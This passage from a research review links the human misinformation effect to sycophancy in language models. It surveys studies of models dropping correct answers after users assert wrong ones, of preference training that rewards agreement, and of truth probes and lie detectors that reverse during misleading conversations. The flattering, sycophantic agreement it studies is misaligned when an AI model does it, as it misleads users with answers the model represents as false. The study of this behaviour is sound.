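Misleading information can also improve memory. In *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, Putnam and colleagues (2017) report two experiments with 72 students each. The students saw six slide shows and then read an account of each show. For every critical detail, they chose among the original item, the suggested item and a new item. They also reported whether they remembered the account differing from the pictures.

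The usual misinformation effect appeared overall. But when students remembered that a detail had changed, they chose the original more often than for details the account had left vague. When they didn't remember a change, they chose it less often. The researchers suggest that noticing a contradiction makes people think back to the original, which gives them extra practice retrieving it.

Students are more likely to notice a change to something they remember well, so some of this advantage would exist even if noticing did not help. Remembering the change still made a separate contribution in a regression that accounted for how memorable each detail was and how accurate each student was in general. That makes a real benefit likely, though the experimenters did not control who noticed.

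Putnam and colleagues also found that people adopted suggestions mostly about details that were hard to remember (a correlation of −0.55). This looks like the reverse of what Payne and colleagues found because the two teams measured different things. Gaps in memory make the effect larger on a test that offers the suggested item. The modified test detects only lost memories, and people have more memories to lose when their memory is good.

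The finding also makes the averages from the modified test harder to interpret. If a suggestion makes some people forget the hammer and prompts others to rehearse it, the two effects partly cancel. A small average drop could then hide a larger loss among people who never noticed the contradiction.

### How much memory is lost, and when

Loftus and colleagues write that the fate of the original memory was an important debate in the 1980s but is no longer a main concern for researchers. No later meta-analysis of the modified test appears to have replaced the one from 1994. Loftus and colleagues still hold that misinformation distorts memory itself, and they cite the replication by Wiechert and colleagues as recent support. The betting test in that replication is evidence against mere compliance, but it is weaker evidence about whether people lost the original memory, since they can sincerely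 adopt a suggestion to fill a gap.

Research on warnings gives a rough idea of how much of the ordinary effect people can undo. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 studies in which people were told just before the test that they had, or might have, received false information. On average, the warning cut the effect to less than half its usual size. It came too late to change what people had stored, so it can only have changed how they searched their memories or what they chose to report. Some of the improvement may also come from answering by elimination. Loftus and colleagues report that in a 2003 study, an immediate warning helped when people had met the misinformation once but not when they had met it repeatedly.

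The evidence supports a modest memory impairment in adults. The average drop of 4 points on the modified test means about 8 people in 100 lose access to the original detail, or roughly one in six of those who would have remembered it. This impairment could explain at most 8 of the 35 points by which misled people scored lower on the ordinary test in McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiments, so most of that drop has other causes.

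Losses of a third or more of the available memories have appeared mainly when the original was conspicuous, several days had passed and the suggestion was more recent. Preschool children showed the largest losses, though not every team found them. When the details are minor and the delay is only minutes, adults lose almost nothing on the modified test but recall noticeably fewer originals when the suggested item is free to come to mind. These recall losses are easier to explain by blocked access than by erasure, because they largely disappear when the test rules out the suggestion. Neither explanation has clear support for the losses after several days.

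## Changing who makes a false claim to a model and who sees its answer

People in a memory experiment may say "screwdriver" to please the experimenter. On the approval-seeking account of sycophancy, a language model may similarly say "Sydney" to agree with its user, because it was trained on human ratings and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. On the updating account, the model treats the user's claim as information, as it would anyone else's, and gives it too much weight. Approval-seeking would be a report bias, whereas updating could change what the model represents as true.

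In an ordinary conversation, the user both makes the false claim and sees the answer, so belief change and report bias predict much the same behavior. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separated the two roles and favored belief updating as the explanation.

### Known answers and lucky guesses

They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each model saw a neutral version of each question and a version with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. This sentence came either with the question or in a follow-up after the model had answered. They used the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored highest, so the false claim was always fairly plausible.

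The team kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the neutral version. Without this step, ordinary mistakes would count as sycophancy. But a correct answer can be a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has narrowed each of the other 30 down to two options. It guesses 15 of these correctly, so the team keeps 85 questions, of which 15 (18%) are lucky guesses. If the model accepts the user's false claim on exactly those 15 questions, it adopts the claim 18% of the time without giving up anything it knew. This is like the case where Mike never noticed the tool.

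With ten options, blind guessing would matter less, since only 3 of the 73 questions kept (4%) would be lucky guesses. A researcher can also remove most lucky guesses by asking each neutral question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and keeping only the questions the model always gets right. With two options and independent guesses, about 4 of the 30 guessed questions would remain, or 5% of the questions kept.

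### The same claim from different speakers

The team kept the false claim the same and changed its source. The claim came from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), someone without credentials such as a friend, an expert such as a professor, a reference work, or several sources that agreed. In another version, it came from a lookup tool that the model had called. Every source led models to change correct answers. Models changed them far more often for the credible sources than for the user, and more often for the user than for the friend.

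The user still relayed most of these claims to the model. Someone who writes "a professor says the answer is B" probably expects to hear B, so a sycophantic model might follow the professor to please the user. To address this objection, a second experiment used prompts in which a professor or another source endorsed one wrong option while the user endorsed a different one. The team swapped the two options between runs. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. If sycophancy toward the user were the main cause, they should have sided with the user more often.

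In a third experiment, the prompt stated that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. A reasoner that updates sensibly would do the same. With ten options, Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner multiplies the odds of the named option by 9*r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the source's accuracy. This factor is 2.25 at 20%, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. Even the 20% source deserves some weight, because blind guessing would be right only 10% of the time.

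Part of the influence may come from naming an option, which Shapira and colleagues did not test separately. In the smaller open models that Yao and colleagues studied, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Naming an option can't explain why the professor has more influence than the friend, since both sentences name one, but it could explain much of the friend's influence. The ranking of speakers also isn't universal, since a user who insisted on an answer generally moved Yao and colleagues' models more than a professor who merely stated one.

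### When only a grader sees the answer

The audience test used the same kind of question but changed who would see the answer. In one condition, the model was told that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, it was told that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never find out what it was. Agreement can please the user only if the user sees it, so a model that agrees in order to please should follow the false claim less when only the grader sees the answer. A model that has accepted the claim should give the same answer in both conditions.

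Shapira and colleagues found that, in all four models, the user's false belief shifted answers toward the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions.

That result would be uninformative if the models had ignored the instructions, so the team checked this in two ways. They asked the models who would receive the answer, whether the user could respond, and what determined the score. They also added a game to the factual question. The model could choose RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, or SAFE, which earned a fixed number regardless. In one version, RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, so RELAY was the better choice when the response went to the user and SAFE was better when it went to the grader. In other versions, SAFE earned more points either way, to detect models that chose RELAY whenever the user would receive the response. The team reports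 that the models understood who the audience was and used this information when it affected the best choice.

This is good evidence against calculated flattery, in which a model infers what answer the user wants and gives it because the user will see it. It is much weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing. Nearly every answer a chat model gives in training is for a user, or for a rater standing in for one, so a model rewarded for agreeing has had little chance to learn to stop when the user is absent.

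The instructions also make the test less sensitive. In both conditions, they told the model that only factual correctness affected its score. A model that flattered users and believed this would have had little to gain from flattery even when the user was watching, so the expected difference between conditions is smaller. But such a model should also have followed the false claim less in both conditions, and the claim still had an effect. The game shows that models can use a statement about the audience to earn points, but they may still have doubted that any user was there.

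Even if the answers were exactly the same for every audience, they would not show whether the original information was still accessible. Mike would say "screwdriver" to the police and write it in his diary whether he trusted Maria over his own memory or her remark had erased his memory of the hammer. To tell these cases apart in a model, a researcher would need to combine the audience test with one that measures access, such as the modified test.

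### Resistance to users and to experts

If yielding to users is part of a general tendency to update, models that resist users should also resist more credible sources. To test this, the team added questions that the models had first got wrong, and had the user or the source endorse the right answer. These questions made up half of the set. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

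Half of the suggestions were correct, so even if Sonnet accepted all of those, it must have accepted at least 56% of the user's false ones to reach 78% overall. Lucky guesses at anything near the rate in the example can't explain that many. Opus appears less sycophantic, but it accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, so it may just hold all its answers more firmly.

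Comparing a model with itself avoids that problem. The team gave models system prompts that warned them against agreeing too readily with the user, similar to but milder than the opposition instructions used in memory research. In two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they also tried adding a correction to the activations. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet models also followed credible sources less. The drop in how often models followed the user was closely correlated with the drop in how often they followed credible sources, at 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the two open ones.

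### Setting a thousand weights to zero

Other researchers have linked sycophancy to particular attention heads and directions in the activations, but most have not examined what else those components do. Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weights in Llama and Qwen that support sycophancy, and tested whether removing them also affected useful updating.

They collected 512 examples per model in which the model had given in to a user. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic answer would become if the weight were zero:

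predicted rise in loss = −*w* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights (about one in ten million) to zero. They used no examples of credible sources or correct suggestions to choose these weights.

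On new questions, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Across twelve tests of reading, knowledge, coding and learning from examples, no score in either model fell by more than 4 points.

Useful updating did suffer. The table shows how far a claim shifted the log-odds of an answer in the direction the claim encouraged.

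| | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of the user's false claims by 35% and the influence of correct claims from reliable sources by 53%, so it reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, respectively.

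The team then selected weights again, using examples with reliable sources and no user claims. About 39% of the new set in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a selection based on factual recall gave about 1%. Sycophancy and the use of reliable sources therefore share some weights, but far from all.

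The role of the shared weights is less clear. They might help a model weigh evidence, or help it adopt whatever answer the prompt asserts. Llama's results fit the second reading, because pruning greatly reduced the effect of claims that asserted an answer but reduced the effect of doubts by only about 15%. In Qwen, pruning reduced the effect of doubts by about a third, which suggests that the weights do more than copy an answer.

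The original numbers also show that the updating is excessive. With four options, a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a shift of about 3.3. A bare "I believe the answer is B" moved Llama by 5.59, which would be appropriate if the user were right 99% of the time. *BASIL* (2025), by Atwell and colleagues, offers a Bayesian framework for separating sycophancy from rational updating. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, cites it as arguing that rational updating alone doesn't explain sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad agree, since they regard sycophancy as updating gone wrong.

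### How training could reward agreement

The best theoretical case for the approval-seeking account comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper with the same first author. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If all agreeing answers to a question earn one reward and all corrections another, the theory gives

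odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

where β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and the gap is positive when agreeing earns more. A model that agrees with a false belief 20% of the time would do so 40% of the time when β × gap is 1, and only 8% of the time when it is −1.

To measure the gap, the researchers had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. A 2025 ChatGPT update fits this pattern. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said these ratings can favor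 agreeable answers and that the change had probably made the model more sycophantic.

Human ratings favor agreement less strongly than this account might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three large datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. For false claims about moral and personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by chatbot users and −2.3 points in one from paid annotators in five countries.

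Yang and colleagues tracked sycophancy through the training of three open models. Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers, before they learn from preferences. After supervised fine-tuning, the three models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

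In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger change in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The share of correct answers it gave up under pushback rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. On Yang and colleagues' pushback test, the same stage raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Yang and colleagues' test escalated through four rebuttals, ending with citations, which probably made the model give in so often before preference training that the rate had less room to rise.

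Blank and colleagues' result supports the view that sycophancy is a learned habit more than the view that it comes from a learned wish for approval. In the part of the data with the strongest effect, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers, and the large model was far more sycophantic. Training on this part alone brought the sycophancy rate to 35%, and swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The researchers found no example in the preference data of a model giving in to a user. The student model learned the habit from differences between its teacher models' answers, without any person rewarding it for agreeing.

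### Evidence that favors one account over the other

Some of the best evidence for updating comes from base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to please users. Yao and colleagues took ten pairs of suggestions, such as a professor's statement and an unreliable stranger's, and compared how strongly each suggestion moved base models and the chat models trained from them. In 196 of 200 cases, the stronger suggestion was the same before and after chat training, and the base models can't have learned this ranking from ratings.

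Base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected without giving a reason or another answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."). Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally certain. When the user said "I think the answer is X" along with the question, the further-trained models adopted X on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew. When the user said it after they had answered, they adopted X on 61% to 100%, and OLMo 2 gave up every one of its most firmly held answers. The user's opinion is no better as evidence after the model has answered, so a learned habit of giving in explains the increase better than the models updating their beliefs does.

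Information about the user also has an effect that belief updating doesn't readily explain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message with a questionable claim. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Knowing who the user is seems more useful for predicting what they would like to hear than for judging a claim, though it may occasionally help with that too.

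The strongest evidence against pure updating is in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's appendix. Some of their test prompts expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which is no evidence that B is correct. Llama gave in to these wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as when users stated a belief or a doubt. Qwen gave in to wishes 73.6% of the time and to stated beliefs or doubts 51.3% of the time. When a system prompt told Llama to avoid being overly agreeable, it gave in to wishes only 4.3% of the time but still gave in to users who offered a reason 79.2% of the time (down from 89.7%). So at least one model can respond very differently to a wish and an argument when told to be less agreeable.

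The audience test could also be more informative if the user stated a wish instead of a belief. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used stated beliefs, which a model may follow because it treats them as evidence. If the user instead writes "I'd be pleased if you said Sydney" and only a grader will see the answer, the model has no evidence for Sydney and no one to please. If it still says Sydney as often as when the user will see the answer, the most likely cause is a habit of going along with the prompt.

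## Probing what a model represents as factual during a conversation

In the tests so far, researchers infer what a model believes from its answers. They can instead use a probe, a classifier that takes the model's activations as input. If the probe can classify whether the model represents a statement as true, they can apply it before and after a misleading conversation and see whether its output changes along with the model's answers.

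Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found that a conversation can reverse the probe's readings on the topic being discussed while leaving its readings on general knowledge mostly unchanged. Whether this is a change of belief depends on what the probe measures, which researchers dispute.

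### Scoring both answers

The team used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They balanced the set so that "Yes" was correct as often as "No", which stops a probe from succeeding by favoring one word. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. This shows how the model represents both the answers it would give and those it would not.

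The probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. The total is a score, φ, which is positive when the probe classifies the answer as factual. A score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%. To summarize a set of questions, the team computed a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (φ of the factual answer − φ of the non-factual answer)

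Here is an invented example with two questions.

| | φ, factual answer | φ, non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: sound in a vacuum | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Before: power of chakras | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| After: sound in a vacuum | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| After: power of chakras | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin falls from 7 to 1 but stays positive even though the second question has flipped, so it makes sense to compute separate margins for general questions and for questions on the conversation's topic, as the team did. The subtraction also cancels any shift that affects both answers equally, much as *d′* is unaffected by a change of criterion. One conversation did cause such a shift, lowering the scores of factual and non-factual answers alike.

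### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first trained a probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer, and added two examples, including one in which the Earth was larger than the sun. After these few exchanges, the probe scored wrong answers to new questions as more factual than right ones. Scores from a probe for ethical and unethical answers also flipped.

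The probe had probably learned to detect the answer Gemma was expected to give, which is also the team's explanation, and the prompt is unlikely to have changed Gemma's beliefs. Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so the expected answer is normally the true one, and a probe trained only on normal cases can learn to detect either. The team therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the questions included, still labeled by what is actually true, because a probe that detects the expected answer would get those wrong.

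This control removes one confusion, but it can't distinguish a probe that reads what is true from one that reads what the current speaker believes. A person who plays along with opposite day and says the Earth is larger than the sun still believes it is smaller, so both probes would pass the test equally easily.

### Consciousness and chakras

The team replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases, the retrained probe's margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while its margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

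Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

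Both Gemma's answers and the probe's readings flipped during the chakras conversation. If the conversation had changed only what Gemma reported, the probe's readings should have stayed the same. This probe therefore gave no evidence that Gemma still represented the correct answers as factual while giving the wrong ones.

The team chose the layer to probe partly by how well it classified general questions in the target conversations, which partly explains why the results on those questions were stable. The choice of layer is a weaker explanation for the reversal on the topic questions, because that reversal appeared throughout the later layers. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because scoring answers about consciousness requires treating it as a fact that the model has no experiences, and philosophers disagree about that.

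The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The smallest model may be harder to mislead, or it may make less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B reversed in the opposite-day test, but it initially answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, so the team had no baseline for the longer conversation.

In another run, Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, and the readings reversed much as before, so the effect doesn't require another model's wording. The run can't show whether authorship matters, because a transformer's activations depend only on the text in its context. A given reply produces the same activations whether the model wrote it or a researcher pasted it in.

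### A new belief or a new role

The conversation probably changed what Gemma represents as true. The probe still classified general facts correctly, so it had not simply stopped working. The change was limited to the topic of the conversation, as it would be if Gemma had learned from it, and Gemma's answers changed too.

A broader theory supports this reading. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the text in a model's context as evidence that updates its beliefs about hidden concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that behavior changes along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. A curve of this kind has the form

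log-odds of the new behavior = starting log-odds + *k* × *N*^(1 − α)

where *N* is the number of examples, *k* is their strength and α makes later examples count for less. With starting log-odds of −4, *k* = 1 and α = 0.5, the new behavior has a probability of 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steady evidence can therefore produce what looks like a sudden conversion. Steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations, shifted the curve, and the theory treats this as another way of changing the same belief.

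But a transcript in which an assistant calls itself a god is strong evidence about what kind of character is speaking, even if it is poor evidence about chakras. Language models learn from text by many speakers who disagree with one another, and representing what a speaker takes to be true helps them predict what that speaker will say next. Gemma may have updated its estimate of who was talking and represented as factual whatever that character would assert. Lampinen and colleagues favor this role-play reading over a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs.

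If the model changes roles while the earlier text stays in place, a belief should carry over, but a probe reading tied to the role should not. The team tested this with a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe readings alternated depending on which side Gemma was playing.

This favors the role-play interpretation, but not decisively, because a model persuaded by each new argument would also swing back and forth, and the role and the latest argument changed together. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the transcript the same and switch only the labels that show which speaker is the model. If the probe readings change with the labels, the role is responsible.

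A second change of role had a weaker effect. At the end of the chakras conversation, the team added an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticizes its earlier replies as misleading. The topic margin moved back toward the correct answers but did not become positive again. Either something from the conversation carried over or the model had only partly left its role. The criticism was also new evidence against the claims, so some recovery would also be expected if the conversation had changed the model's beliefs.

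The team also tested exchanges in which the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one, then probed the story's subject. A story about a civilization inside the sun changed the readings very little. One about a conscious language model also named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had.

On the role-play interpretation, the model stayed an assistant who had written some fiction, and the second story had more effect because its hero resembled the model. But a model that updates on evidence should also ignore a story that is plainly made up. The result therefore shows that mentioning a claim is not enough to reverse the probe readings, but it doesn't favor either explanation. A sober reference article that makes the same false claims would be a better test, because it gives the model reason to believe them but no character to play.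 A large change in the readings would then suggest that the model's beliefs had changed.

### What truth probes pick up

Both readings assume that the probe tracks something like truth, even if only truth according to a character. But probes learn from labeled examples, and many properties other than truth can match the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list some in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, including being commonly believed, being easy to verify online and being "believed by person X".

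They also showed that a probe can fail badly when statements are simply negated. They trained probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using plain statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of scientific statements but only 37–41% of the negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53–60%.

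Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the choice of layer explains part of this problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from early layers classified plain statements about cities almost perfectly but reversed the labels on nearly all the negated ones, while probes from the middle layers handled both. A clean reversal can therefore mean that a probe was tracking something other than truth. This fault is unlikely in the Gemma experiment, which used later layers and balanced answers, but it shows that interpreting a reversed result requires ruling out more than one explanation.

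The wording of the prompt also affects probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement, the direction that best separated true from false became nearly perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Probes trained on an easy task can also fail on a harder version. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 with five cities, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe could not detect it.

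### Alice's opinion

Some researchers have tried to avoid labels altogether. One method, contrast-consistent search, gives a probe two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains it to assign them confident probabilities that add up to one. For each question, it minimizes

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies this condition perfectly, although researchers had hoped that few things besides knowledge would. For example, a probe could output *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 when a question mentions a character named Alice, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms would be zero for every question, even though the probe had learned nothing about the answers.

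Their experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, showed that this happens in practice. The team gave it film reviews, each followed by a randomly chosen statement that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the tone of the review poorly. In a subtler version, the examples showed Alice answering questions correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes trained with contrast-consistent search then predicted the wrong answers Alice would give to new questions about companies.

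This sounds much like a probe that follows the role a model is playing. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the film-review experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Supervised probes, which are trained on labeled answers, worked well in all their experiments, and the main Gemma probe was also supervised. When Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search on Gemma, it often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

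### Training a probe to ignore the role

If the role-play reading is right in general, having a model play a character with false beliefs should reverse a truth probe. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* with 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected false answers from models playing these characters and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants.

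A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the character's prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers after that prompt, so that only the answers differed. Three further tests set truth against a property that often accompanies it:

- The false answer was the more likely one, because the context rewarded wrong answers.
- A character privately held the false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
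- The false answer obeyed a formatting instruction, while the true one broke it.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every false answer scores higher than every true one.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Private belief | Instruction |
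|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four rows show existing types of probe, and the last shows the team's own. Its extra training examples included an instruction to give the wrong answer, a control very similar to opposite day. The perfect scores on likelihood and instructions are unsurprising because the team designed the training data to remove those confusions. The 0.98 score with the characters is more impressive because the training data contained no characters. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, also found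 that existing probes can fail in new settings, as von Klinski and colleagues report.

The new probe scored at least 0.90 on both character tests in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B. It kept separating true from false while Gemma played a flat-earther, whereas another probe with a similar control reversed in the same model after a conversation about chakras. Role-playing alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal.

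Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompts had little effect. When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to be a historical figure, it adopted the identity in every test, but the false beliefs of that person's era still scored close to other falsehoods on the same topics. They scored slightly higher for all 15 characters, so the role had some influence, but far too little to make the beliefs look true.

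The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Von Klinski and colleagues used a single question and answer, and their probe read the marker at the end of the reply. The Gemma conversations were longer, included replies in which the model had already endorsed the claims, and covered the model's own nature as well as the outside world. The two probes may also have detected different things. A model could represent both what its character holds to be true and what it would say as an ordinary assistant, and the training examples would determine which one a probe detects. Running both probes on the same long conversation would show whether they disagree.

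### When a representation counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation in a model a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the readings decoded from it are mostly right on subjects where the model should have the relevant information. Coherence means that the readings are logically consistent, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values and rewording a statement doesn't change its value. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Use means that the model uses the representation to produce its output.

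Levinstein and Herrmann describe an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong, so his nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he invests according to his own tips. A probe can likewise extract accurate answers from information that the model uses quite differently.

After the chakras conversation, a single direction in Gemma's activations gave correct readings for general facts and reversed ones for chakras. This raises a problem under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, because the direction would need a different decoding for each subject. The reversal could mean that Gemma now represented the false answers as true, or that it still represented them as false but with the encoding reversed. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither can Gemma's wrong answers,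 because a model can give an answer that it represents as false.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether Gemma uses what the probe read. The researchers read the activations after the answer was already in the text, so those activations can't have caused it. In a separate test, they steered Gemma just before it answered, along a direction that made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. The same steering made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. This shows that an intervention can have the opposite effect in a new context. But the test used a different direction at a different point in the text, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses what the probe read.

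Sturgeon and colleagues provide a little evidence that probe scores are related to behavior. They challenged models fine-tuned to play historical figures on false claims the models had apparently just made. The models stood by about 27% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation above average and 7% of those one standard deviation below. The link is weak, and a correlation can't show that the models used the representation.

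Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change within a conversation, but suggest that some should perhaps remain stable as new information comes in. By that standard, a representation that flips with each turn of an argument is a poor candidate for a belief, even if it affects what the model says.

### Probing the false claim about Sydney

To apply this to the capital of Australia, a researcher would train the probe on plain facts, on forced wrong answers, and on cases where a character sincerely holds a false belief. Opposite day doesn't include the last group. The researcher should choose the layer using other conversations, so that the choice can't favor a particular result.

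The model would then get the same separate yes/no questions about Canberra, Sydney and Darwin as in the sensitivity test, each once with "Yes" and once with "No" filled in. If the false claim changes only the report, the model will name Sydney when asked, but the readings will match those from the neutral prompt. If the model has come to represent the claim as true, "Yes" should score higher for Sydney and lower for Canberra, since a country normally has one capital. The reading for Darwin should barely move. If all three move, the probe may have stopped working in the new context.

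Two variations would help interpret a change. In one, the claim comes from a reference work instead of the model's earlier replies, which removes the role but keeps the evidence. In the other, the model is told only that Alice believes the capital is Sydney and that she is usually wrong about geography. If "Yes" for Sydney rises just as much in this case, the probe is measuring Alice's opinion.

Even a steady probe reading would not fully show whether the model can access the answer. The question contains the word "Canberra", so this tests recognition. A model could correctly classify the right answer when it appears in the question but fail to produce it unprompted.

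## Tracing whether the correct answer survives inside a model that gives the wrong one

Researchers can also test access by changing a model's computation partway through. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" because of a user's claim, but answers "Canberra" when researchers remove that claim's influence. In that case, the misled computation still contained what the model needed to answer correctly. Several teams have tried this since 2025, and their results mostly suggest that the model retrieves the wrong item while the right one remains available.

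### Four tools

The logit lens shows which answer a model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. Researchers take the activations at the last token after that layer and apply the calculation the model normally uses only after its final layer. This gives a provisional probability for every answer, but it can detect an answer only if it is already in the form the model uses for output.

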